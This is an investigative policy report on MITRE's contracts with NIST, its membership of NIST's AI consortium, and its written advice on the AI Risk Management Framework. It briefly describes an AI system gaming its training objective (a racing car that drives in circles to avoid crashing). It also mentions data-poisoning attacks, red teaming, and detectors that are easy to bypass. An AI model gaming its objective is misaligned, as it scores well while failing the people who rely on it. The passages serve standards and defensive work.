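# MITRE's work with NIST on AI standards, testing and the AI consortium

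## The research center MITRE runs for NIST, and what NIST pays for

The MITRE Corporation is an American not-for-profit company that runs research centers for federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901 and now part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, guidelines and standards, and has no regulatory powers. NIST pays MITRE to run a cybersecurity research center and, since December 2025, two AI centers. It also counts MITRE as a member of the group of outside organizations that works with it on AI measurement. MITRE has sent NIST written advice on AI risk, and it tests AI systems, presenting itself as a neutral tester. These ties are relevant to how much influence MITRE has over federal AI standards and whether it is as neutral as it claims.

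### What an FFRDC is

MITRE operates six federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An outside organization runs each FFRDC for a sponsoring agency under a long-term contract. MITRE (2025) counts 42 FFRDCs in the country and dates the first to 1948. Besides NIST, the main sponsors of MITRE's centers are the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Treasury with the Internal Revenue Service, and the departments of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services.

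The rules for FFRDCs are in section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. An FFRDC is meant to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Unlike an ordinary contractor, its operator gets access to government data, suppliers' data (some of it sensitive or proprietary), and federal employees, equipment and buildings. In return, the center must act objectively and independently in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor, and have no organizational conflicts of interest. These conflicts arise when a firm's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, for example when a company helps write the specification for a product it also sells.

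The center is also not supposed to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. The long-standing text of the rule states only that the government does not intend this. The rewritten version in *FAR Overhaul*, which agencies have been able to adopt since 2025 ahead of formal rule-making, uses "must not". The agreement between sponsor and center has to stop the center from competing for federal contracts, but that restriction does not cover the parent organization's business outside the center, which matters for a company like MITRE.

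The sponsor funds, manages and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use. Under the rewritten rules, it also needs enough in-house expertise to judge the work and controls to keep the price reasonable. An agreement lasts five years at most. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether another source could meet that need, and whether the center has stayed objective and run at a sensible cost. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew.

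MITRE describes FFRDCs as bodies that the government funds but does not control. That description is generous, because under the rules the agency funds the center, has a full view of its affairs and decides every five years whether to continue the arrangement. The rules do a good deal to keep an operator independent of companies with something to sell, but much less to keep it independent of its sponsor, since an operator that wants to be renewed has some reason not to displease the agency.

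### How NIST created its center

NIST founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), now in Rockville, Maryland, in February 2012 with the state and Montgomery County. Engineers from companies, universities and government work together there, using products already on the market to build example solutions to common security problems. In 2013 NIST proposed a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to support the NCCoE. By June, according to slides in NIST's *Update to VCAT* (2013), NIST was answering questions about the plan from the White House budget office and the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors.

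Few people objected formally. In *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (January 2014), NIST counted 46 commenters and three comments against the center, plus two against government spending in general. Another 43 commenters mostly asked about the procurement, which suggests that some were considering bidding. The low number of opponents is therefore weak evidence that industry liked the idea.

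The objections were reasonable. Two commenters wrote that hundreds of private firms could do the work. NIST agreed that firms had the skills, but said that companies seeking profit and future contracts would be less objective. Two commenters had anticipated that kind of argument, writing that firms can cure conflicts of interest by selling parts of their business and that purchasing law already has provisions to prevent them. NIST's response was partly circular, since it relied on FFRDCs being designed to avoid conflicts. Its better argument was that whoever ran the center could see the intellectual property of many rival companies working in the same laboratory, and those companies would have to trust the operator.

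Another commenter doubted that NIST had ruled out existing FFRDCs. NIST had looked at 40 and found only one with cybersecurity in its mission and vision statement, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose remit it judged too narrow. NIST also received a warning about cost, and conceded that once it had chosen an operator, it could place further work within the contract's scope without another competition. As a safeguard, it would negotiate the cost and terms of each order before the work began.

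Industry continued to complain about FFRDCs. In 2019 Federal News Network reported that the Professional Services Council had told senators that the Defense Department was giving FFRDCs sole-source work that private firms could do equally well for less money. The council did not name MITRE, but John Weiler, who headed the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, accused MITRE of advising on programs and then winning the work that followed. His examples, which included Army intelligence software, came from defense programs and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, not from NIST. A MITRE spokeswoman answered that the Defense Department decides what work to assign, through a process that the Government Accountability Office had reviewed favorably. Weiler's charges are one critic's allegations, but they raise the same concern that commenters had raised in 2013–14, this time about MITRE specifically.

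### The $5 billion ceiling and the actual spending

In September 2014, NIST announced that it had awarded MITRE the contract to run the agency's first FFRDC, now called the National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF). The contract covers research, engineering and technical support; operations management; and facilities management. Federal staff kept overall management of the NCCoE. Selinger (2014) reported that MITRE expected to employ about 40 security specialists and to work with two University of Maryland campuses.

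NIST started with three tasks worth about $29 million in total. The contract had a base period of five years and four five-year options, with a maximum of $5 billion over the whole 25 years. NIST does not have to spend close to that maximum, because this is an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract. The parties agree on the scope, the terms and an upper limit, and the agency then buys what it wants through separate orders, each with its own price. Money is obligated only when the government legally commits it to an order.

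Obligations so far are far below the contract's ceiling. HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract data, lists about $233 million in its record of the contract, *DOCSB134114CQ0010*, last updated in March 2025. Another figure on the same page is about $229 million. Either amount is around 5 percent of the ceiling after more than ten years, or some $22 million a year. At that pace, obligations would reach about $560 million by 2039, a ninth of the ceiling.

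Under one order, for example, MITRE managed the NCCoE's facilities and operational technology from September 30, 2024, to September 29, 2025, for $3,388,997, according to Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE*. Like the contract as a whole, the order was awarded for less than its ceiling, which was $5,211,615. This work is building management, an unlikely source of influence over AI standards. Still, running and maintaining facilities accounted for 15 percent of the roughly $170 million in contract money that HigherGov sorts by budget line.

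Other agencies also use the center, as NIST said in 2014 they might. According to HigherGov, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used the contract in September 2025 for an order of up to $8.2 million to support the CVE list, the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The Space Force placed an order for cybersecurity help the same month. It was worth up to $1.9 million, but the government had obligated only about $202,000 of that when HigherGov last updated its entry. The total for all orders under the contract is therefore larger than NIST's own spending on MITRE.

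### The 2024 renewal and the center's output

In October 2024 MITRE (2024) announced that NIST had renewed the contract through 2029. Counting from 2014, this is the second of the four options. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, said the comprehensive review before the renewal had confirmed both the need for the center and the choice of MITRE, though this is MITRE's own account of its evaluation. The renewal shows that NIST was satisfied enough to continue, but NIST had not put the contract out to competition since 2014, when it received three bids.

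The center's best-known products are practice guides that show organizations how to build secure systems from commercial products. NIST publishes them in its Special Publication 1800 series. MITRE's *National Cybersecurity FFRDC (NCF)* also lists work on security for household devices, on satellite security, and on "zero trust" architecture, in which a network keeps checking every user and device wherever they are. The item closest to AI standards is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, a shared vocabulary for attacks that make machine-learning models malfunction. The center's staff developed it with industry and academia, and MITRE presents it as groundwork for NIST's technical standards and tools for trustworthy AI. If so, MITRE employees helped choose the terms that later standards use to describe attacks on AI, a more direct route to influence than anything in the dollar figures.

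### The two AI Economic Security Centers

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced that it was investing $20 million in two new centers with MITRE. The AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity is meant to help American factories make high-value goods more efficiently. The AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats deals with cyberattacks on services such as power and water. Both are meant to develop AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some autonomy, and get industry to use them. NIST tied the centers to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and said it would rely on existing resources. It described the agreement as building on the partnerships of its unit for evaluating advanced AI.

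MITRE (2025) said that it would operate both centers, building on its role at the NCF. Neither announcement named the contract. In the order number for the infrastructure center, HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770170*, the part before the hyphen is the number of the NCF contract. The center is therefore an order under the 2014 agreement, worth $9,885,000 and running from October 30, 2025, to October 29, 2026. HigherGov estimates a staff of 52. NIST pays on a cost-plus-fixed-fee basis, reimbursing MITRE's allowable costs and adding a set fee. The record is labeled "full and open competition" but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", presumably because the label refers to the 2014 competition. NIST had conceded that this situation could arise. One year of the new center costs more than 40 percent of what the whole contract had averaged annually, so it is a large addition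 to MITRE's work for NIST.

It is less clear which contract covers the manufacturing center. NIST spoke of a single award, which suggests the same contract, but no public order for this center has turned up under it. Subtracting the infrastructure order from the $20 million leaves about $10.1 million, which may be the manufacturing center's share or may include money for later infrastructure work. Under the rewritten rules, all work that an agency places with an FFRDC must fit the center's purpose, mission, scope or special competency. An AI system that detects intrusions into a power grid clearly fits a cybersecurity center, but work on factory productivity does not obviously fit, so NIST would have to explain the connection or use another agreement.

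In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NIST signed a memorandum with the Department of Energy's Office of Science and offered the two MITRE centers as part of its contribution. NIST said the manufacturing center had launched a project on making drones for civilian and military use, which aims to use AI to raise production capability tenfold in two years. NIST did not give the starting level, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the project succeeds. FFRDC rules prohibit quantity production unless legislation authorizes it. If the center operates as part of an FFRDC, MITRE can develop and demonstrate methods, but other companies would have to build the drones in volume.

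The infrastructure center's task under the Genesis Mission is to speed up the development and use of agents that find and repair security breaches very quickly in power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare. NIST described both efforts as two-year sprints that should produce commercially usable results and methods that other sectors can copy. MITRE's Brian Abe, who directs the NCF, had spoken of making an exponential impact within three years. The infrastructure order ran for one year, so either plan needs money or time beyond it.

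The drone project is the only concrete activity that NIST had reported by August 2026. MITRE's *August 2026* newsletter still described what the centers "will" do and named no finished tool, evaluation or publication. That is little public output ten months into a one-year order, although security work for infrastructure operators may well produce results that nobody wants to publish.

Reactions to the launch were mostly friendly. Nearly everyone reporters contacted for CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* favored more collaboration between government and industry. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio wanted the center to begin with water and power, including their industrial control systems and supply chains, and to give the operators of those systems a real part in the work. Barlet said too many such centers are "built by technologists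 for technologists", while the operators answer to Congress when something fails. Abe promised to collaborate with industry partners, but that does not fully address Barlet's concern, because those partners could be software vendors rather than water utilities.

Barlet's question about who gets to shape the work also applies to NIST's standards, but the contracts are not enough to answer it. They show how much money NIST has committed, for what duties and for how long. In September 2025, NIST had an order with MITRE titled "Cybersecurity and AI Resource Development Support Services", according to a list by Starbridge, a seller of procurement data. The title makes it likely that MITRE staff help to prepare NIST's material on AI. It does not show which passages they drafted, what federal staff changed, or whether the text would have been different with another contractor.

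## MITRE's membership of NIST's AI consortium

MITRE is a member of the NIST AI Consortium, the group of outside organizations that work with NIST on AI measurement. Membership could plausibly bring influence, because some members draft material for future standards. NIST publishes the members' names but not what each of them does, so it is hard to tell how much MITRE contributes.

### The AI Safety Institute and the consortium

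The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as a unit of NIST that would evaluate advanced AI models and write guidance on their safety. The institute could deal directly with AI developers. The same month, NIST began recruiting for the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which came under the institute and brought in companies, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said the technology was emerging so quickly that the institute had to be "highly interactive", and that the consortium could help the community's approach to safety keep up.

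When the consortium launched in February 2024, NIST gave it a share of the tasks in President Biden's executive order on AI. These included guidelines for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave), testing what models can do, and watermarking AI-generated content. Members were also supposed to help put the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIST's voluntary guidance from January 2023, into practice. The consortium had more than 290 members when they first met in person in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. At the meeting, members presented work on a template for sharing risk data, safeguards against misuse, and ways to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

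The Trump administration redirected both bodies. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The official statement, published in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), included a complaint about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. SSTI reported that the new center would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It would still evaluate the capabilities and risks of AI systems, so the change was smaller than dropping "safety" from the name might suggest.

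On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting the use of American AI. Some of the earlier safety work continued, including that of the group on chemical and biological security.

### "Super intelligence" and CAISSI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order instead uses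 the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That would presumably include an ordinary spam filter. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the meaning could still change.

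CAISI then became CAISSI. In the new name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, "AI" stands for "Advancing Innovation". The center's duties are close to those it had in 2025. Its staff help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and test American and foreign systems for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They also have an advocacy role, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

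The consortium still had "AI" in its name on October 20, 2026, but NIST was by then asking applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). For anyone tracing MITRE's role, this mainly means that NIST's documents now use two sets of terms for the same subject.

### When MITRE joined

MITRE joined the consortium after its founding. NIST's inaugural list of February 7, 2024, which named more than 200 organizations, does not include MITRE, but the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 includes "MITRE Corporation". Neither list gives joining dates, and no announcement from NIST or MITRE has turned up, so the exact date within that period is unknown.

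MITRE could have joined in either of two ways. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest before its first deadline, January 15, 2024. It later stopped taking new letters but could still admit organizations that had already sent one, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Membership grew considerably during 2024, and MITRE may have been admitted then from among those organizations. Alternatively, it could have applied in 2026, when NIST reopened the consortium and planned to start reviewing applications in June.

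MITRE's absence in 2024 is a little surprising, given that it had been running NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCF, for almost ten years. The consortium's first member list included the RAND Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also operate FFRDCs, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which is one, so MITRE's role as an FFRDC operator does not explain its absence. MITRE may have applied late or not at all, or the two sides may have taken a long time to agree on terms. Either way, MITRE could reach NIST without the consortium. It already had the NCF contract, and in 2024 it sent NIST advice on the AI executive order.

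The October 2026 list has about 190 entries, a few of which are different parts of the same university. The consortium has therefore shrunk by roughly a third since late 2024, perhaps partly because existing members had to accept the new scope. NIST's announcement in May said that they must sign an amendment to their agreements, although the abstract of the formal notice, NIST (2026), said only that they "may be asked" to. Some may have declined or not yet signed. Hugging Face, Stanford and Princeton were all on the inaugural list but are missing from the later one. MITRE is one of several organizations with a lot of defense work that joined after the launch, as did Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX. Its presence on the October list suggests that it accepted the current terms, through either the amendment or a new agreement, depending on when it joined.

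### What members agree to

An organization applies by sending NIST a letter describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or services it would use. NIST screens applicants and then accepts those with complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so MITRE's membership is not evidence that NIST preferred it to other testers.

Members normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST, though NIST can use another kind of agreement for organizations legally barred from signing one. Under federal law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but cannot pay its partner. If MITRE signed a CRADA, NIST does not pay it for its membership, unlike its work under the NCF contract.

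NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise in at least one area, such as test methods, security vulnerabilities or governance. It also expects them to provide models, data or products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for workshops. Everyone who takes part, even informally, must be named in their organization's CRADA, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST must therefore know which MITRE employees are involved, but the public member list contains only organizations.

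NIST's public guidance gives much less detail about who owns the results. The 2023 FAQs refer readers to the CRADA for its intellectual property provisions, and NIST now offers the CRADA template to applicants who qualify. Ownership matters when the product is a test method, because a method anyone can use is more likely to become a common standard than one its inventor controls.

Members also have little freedom to talk about the consortium. The amended CRADA limits them to a set statement that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them. They can repost NIST's announcements, and they must send NIST any op-ed draft before publishing it. MITRE's silence about its role is therefore weak evidence that the role is small. These rules are hard to reconcile with the 2023 FAQs, in which NIST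 promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". In 2026 NIST offered the complete list of activities only to members.

NIST did publish the outlines of six task groups for 2026:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft group writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
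- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group helps build tools for ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models.
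- The AI Documentation Cards group designs standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring what AI can do in those fields.

The zero drafts are the most direct way to influence standards. Participants make them as thorough as they can, and NIST then submits them to the private bodies that develop voluntary standards. Those bodies can change the text, but the people who write a full first draft have a good chance of setting the standard's structure and definitions. If MITRE staff helped write the drafts, membership could give MITRE considerable influence over the standards.

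No public task group, workshop or consortium document has been found that names MITRE as a participant. NIST's account of the December 2024 meeting lists the topics of the presentations but not the presenters, and its descriptions of the six groups don't name any member organizations. NIST expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. It was still inviting applications in October, though this is little indication of how far the groups had got.

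PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of the May notice, reported that any national-security research would take place in separate groups, and that NIST alone would decide who could join them. Consortium membership would not be enough for MITRE to join these groups, though its experience with defense agencies might help.

### The institute's direct agreements

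Much of the institute's testing takes place under separate agreements with individual companies. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when NIST said the institute would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models. CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

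The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. They allow government evaluators to test models before public release, and in classified settings if necessary. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets evaluators see what a model can do when it does not refuse. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five companies are also on the October 2026 consortium list (Google DeepMind under its parent, Google), so membership evidently did not replace a direct agreement for this kind of work.

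MITRE doesn't develop frontier models, so it would have little reason to sign an agreement like these. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, is a better comparison. It also belongs to the consortium, but it has its own CRADA with the institute, announced in February 2025. The first benchmark from that partnership, DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a particular substance. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway.

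FedScoop also cites Max Fenkell, who heads Scale's policy work, as saying that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale supplied experience in building evaluations. Outsiders can learn far less about MITRE's part in the consortium.

No comparable agreement between the institute and MITRE has turned up, though NIST may not announce every agreement. The institute has announced a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI for federal purchasing and a CRADA with OpenMined. OpenMined is a nonprofit, which suggests that MITRE's nonprofit status would not be an obstacle. MITRE has less need of such an agreement than Scale does, because NIST can order AI work from MITRE under the NCF contract, as it did for at least one of the two AI centers.

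The membership list is good evidence that MITRE passed NIST's screening and has an official channel to the people working on AI measurement. Deere & Company and the New York Public Library have the same channel, so membership alone does not show influence. Showing that would require knowing which groups MITRE's staff joined and what text or test methods they supplied. MITRE's letter of interest would be a good place to start, since applicants must describe the role they intend to play. NIST tells current applicants that it will not treat the contents of these letters as proprietary, so a public records request for MITRE's letter might well succeed.

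## What MITRE advised NIST on managing AI risk

Outsiders can see little of what MITRE does in the consortium, but its written advice to NIST is public. Between 2019 and 2024, MITRE sent NIST at least four detailed responses on AI standards and risk. The 2022 response is the most useful for judging influence because MITRE was commenting on a draft of the AI RMF, and readers can compare its requests with the text NIST published nine months later.

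### The framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate, within the law and the norms of its industry. But where severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk.

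NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, a hospital that wants to buy software to read X-rays, for example, would decide who is responsible for the software and what rules they follow. Under Map, it would work out what the software is for, whom its errors could hurt and whether the job needs AI at all. Under Measure, it would test the software in conditions like its own wards and keep checking after installation. Under Manage, it would decide which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and make sure someone can switch the software off.

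NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that a system does its job correctly and keeps doing so. The others are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, with harmful bias kept under control. These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce.

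NIST asked for public input in 2021, then published a concept paper, a first draft in March 2022 and a second that August. It also held three workshops before releasing version 1.0 in January 2023. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST used comments on the first draft to write the second, so MITRE's April 2022 comments arrived in time for NIST to act on them.

### MITRE's advice before the draft

In February 2019 President Trump ordered a plan for federal work on AI standards, and NIST asked the public for ideas. MITRE (2019) recommended first agreeing on terminology, then building a framework covering data, processes and risks, and only then writing standards. MITRE was already helping NIST with terminology through the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

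MITRE also urged NIST to shorten its usual process of proposals, analysis and public comment, partly because it feared that China would supply the AI that runs complex infrastructure. NIST evidently did not take that advice for the AI RMF, on which it later spent about eighteen months and several rounds of comment. NIST did produce a framework, as MITRE had wanted, but it did so on Congress's orders.

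One of the two main points in MITRE's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) was that the framework should cover malicious attacks on AI, such as poisoning the data used to train a stock-trading algorithm. Security teams can estimate the risk of ordinary cyberattacks from long records, but they had few records of attacks on AI. MITRE offered ATLAS, its public catalog of such attacks, built from cases contributed by companies.

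MITRE also advised NIST to consider how mature an organization is in its use of AI, and offered its own maturity model, which covers strategy and budget, organization, technology, data, and performance. The evidence for this advice was thin. MITRE cited a survey in which nearly eight in ten organizations working on AI said that projects had stalled, which suggests that AI projects are difficult but not that mature organizations deploy safer systems. NIST did not adopt a maturity scale. Its optional "profiles" serve part of the same purpose, since an organization can use them to compare its current risk management with its target and plan how to close the gap.

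### The comments on the first draft

MITRE (2022) sent NIST 27 pages of comments, including 55 line edits. Its first complaint was that the draft's scope, algorithms that "learn from data", was too narrow for a document meant to last.

MITRE also proposed a new technical characteristic, "Specification (Goal Alignment)", meaning how well the objective used in training matches what people want. MITRE wrote that a racing car trained not to crash might drive in circles. The car would score perfectly on its training objective but be useless. This is a simple case of what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem, and it was arguably MITRE's most forward-looking request.

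MITRE also worried that an AI risk management framework would duplicate NIST's existing Risk Management Framework for information security, and that people would confuse the two. It preferred an AI "overlay" for SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, which would adapt the existing controls to AI and add new ones where necessary. MITRE argued that AI has "only a few unique" risks beyond those of other digital systems. This is hard to reconcile with its 2021 response, in which it stressed how poorly existing controls and risk frameworks dealt with attacks on AI, although a few new risks can still be serious.

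Among its smaller requests, MITRE asked NIST to add "traceability" to the list of trustworthy characteristics, meaning that an organization can trace and audit its models and code. Without good records, a customer may be unable to fix a model whose performance starts to slip after the contractor that built it has gone. MITRE also asked NIST to separate security from resilience and to give examples of the difficulties smaller organizations would face.

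MITRE criticized NIST's draft for defining risk only by impact and likelihood. It wanted NIST to include threat, vulnerability and resilience, and to specify who bears the risk. Yet in 2019 MITRE had itself proposed a model of threats to AI based on the likelihood of a vulnerability and the severity of its impact.

### What NIST changed

| MITRE's request in 2022 | What NIST did in the 2023 text |
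|---|---|
| Cover more than systems that learn from data | Covered machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| Show a fuller AI lifecycle, and show it earlier | Moved it from section 6 to section 2 and ran it from planning to monitoring |
| Add traceability to the characteristics | Left it off the list, but encouraged records of where training data came from |
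| Add goal alignment to the characteristics | Left it off the list, but warned that people can game measurements |
| Define risk by threat, vulnerability, impact and resilience | Kept likelihood and harm |
| Give a source for the definition of risk | Cited an international standard and a White House budget office circular |
| Give examples of smaller organizations' difficulties | Wrote that they may face different challenges, without examples |
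| Separate security from resilience | Called them "distinct" but kept them under one heading |
| Explain the term "override" or remove it | Kept it without explanation |

NIST made the changes MITRE wanted to the scope and the lifecycle, but credits other bodies for both. It adapted the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and an international standard, and the lifecycle diagram from the OECD. MITRE may have helped to persuade NIST that the draft was too narrow, but it did not supply the replacement.

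MITRE suggested opening the passage on fairness with a statement that, according to MITRE's note, was already in an earlier paragraph of NIST's draft. MITRE's version said that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity by addressing" bias and discrimination, and NIST's final passage opens with almost the same sentence. This is the closest match in wording between MITRE's suggestions and the final text, but MITRE influenced at most where the sentence went.

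The passage on accountability offers slightly better evidence. NIST's draft held individual human operators and their organizations answerable for what AI systems do. MITRE objected that developers and leaders were the ones responsible, and NIST dropped the sentence. MITRE also complained that a sentence in the same paragraph, beginning "Grounding organizational practices", made no sense. NIST changed "Grounding" to "Maintaining" and kept nearly everything else. This edit looks like a response to a specific complaint, possibly MITRE's, though other readers could easily have objected to the same word.

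NIST also rejected a more important change, to an item under Manage on ways to deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. MITRE wanted to add systems that "otherwise cause harm to stakeholders". Without those words, the item does not clearly cover a system that works as intended but still hurts people, although NIST's general advice to stop dangerous systems would cover severe cases.

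Even a perfect match between MITRE's advice and NIST's final text would not prove that MITRE caused the change. NIST said it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations, and many of them probably noticed the same weaknesses, as NIST's own staff may have. Good evidence of influence would be an unusual request that only MITRE made and that NIST added to the final text. Finding one would mean reading all the other comments, and even then MITRE staff might have raised the point first in a workshop or through their contract work. The rejections are easier to interpret because they show that NIST was willing to turn down a contractor it had worked with for years.

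NIST may later have met one of MITRE's larger requests. By the end of 2025, it was working on SP 800-53 control overlays for securing AI systems, much as MITRE had suggested in 2022. It planned to report on them at a January 2026 workshop about its Cyber AI Profile, whose community of interest is run by the NCCoE. Any influence MITRE had on the overlays may have come through its contract work for the NCCoE rather than its comments.

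### The 2024 advice

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave NIST a long list of AI tasks. MITRE (2024) advised the agency to treat them as one program, modeled on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so it could see overlaps and deal with the largest risks first.

MITRE mainly argued that testers should examine an AI system in the setting where people will use it. They would first break down and rank what could go wrong, then design investigations of the most important risks, simulating the system's work if necessary. They would then pool their findings so that others could reuse them. MITRE had just opened a laboratory to develop this approach and suggested that the results could inform NIST's guidance and the work of the new AI Safety Institute.

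It proposed three kinds of evaluation:

- Technology evaluations test what an algorithm can do.
- Scenario evaluations test a whole system, including its human operators, in a particular application.
- Operational evaluations take place at a real site. Testers there often lack a reliable record of the right answers, so they look at things like the effect on workflow.

MITRE took these categories from NIST's own work on biometrics. In August 2026 NIST published a draft guide to evaluation, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which also recognizes that many parts of an evaluation depend on the application. Because the categories came from NIST, the resemblance is weak evidence that MITRE influenced the draft.

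MITRE recommended that red teams, the people who attack a system to test it, work with those building and defending it. They should look for ways in, design an attack, carry it out and measure the damage. MITRE warned NIST not to treat the results as a complete account of a system's risks, since some weaknesses of generative AI were probably still unknown. It was also cautious about watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content, citing research that found them easy to bypass.

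MITRE warned that any change to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, permanently compromises the original safety measurements. "Compromises" is too strong if it means that the model becomes less safe, because further training can strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. But the old test results may no longer apply, so it is sensible to test the model again.

MITRE also asked NIST to promote the sharing of information about AI incidents, with quick anonymous reports inside a trusted group and public reports for everyone else. More than two years later, NIST was still at an early stage of this work. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, and NIST listed information sharing among the areas for future work. NIST attributed the effort to the AI Action Plan, not to outside advice.

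MITRE sounded more patient about standards than it had in 2019. It wrote that standardizing too early can stifle innovation, while waiting too long can leave customers dependent on one vendor. It advised NIST to wait until industry agreed that a technology was ready. This would give companies, including those that would rather not have a standard, considerable power over the timing.

All four responses promoted MITRE's own work. In 2019 it recommended ATT&CK, its catalog of cyberattack methods; in 2021, ATLAS and the maturity model; in 2022, ATLAS again, alongside tools from Microsoft and IBM; and in 2024, ATLAS, the new laboratory and a testing process it had developed for the Defense Department. Wider use of its methods could bring MITRE more government work, though it does not sell products. In 2019 it disclosed that it ran a research center for NIST. In the three later responses, it mentioned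 that it runs several such centers but not that NIST sponsors one, which a member of the public reading the comments might not know.

### The revision of the framework

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the AI RMF remained in place. The AI Action Plan then directed NIST to revise it and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide from a seller of risk-management templates, reported in March 2026 that version 1.1 had not appeared. In June, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page confirmed that the revision was under way but gave no timetable. Before the Action Plan, NIST had expected to review the framework with formal public input by 2028.

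The required deletions would affect the section on workforce diversity, and perhaps the sentence on equity that MITRE wanted to move. The deletions have little to do with MITRE's main requests from 2022, but NIST could reconsider traceability and goal alignment during a revision. If NIST publishes the comments it receives, as it did for earlier drafts, readers can check whether MITRE has repeated those requests.

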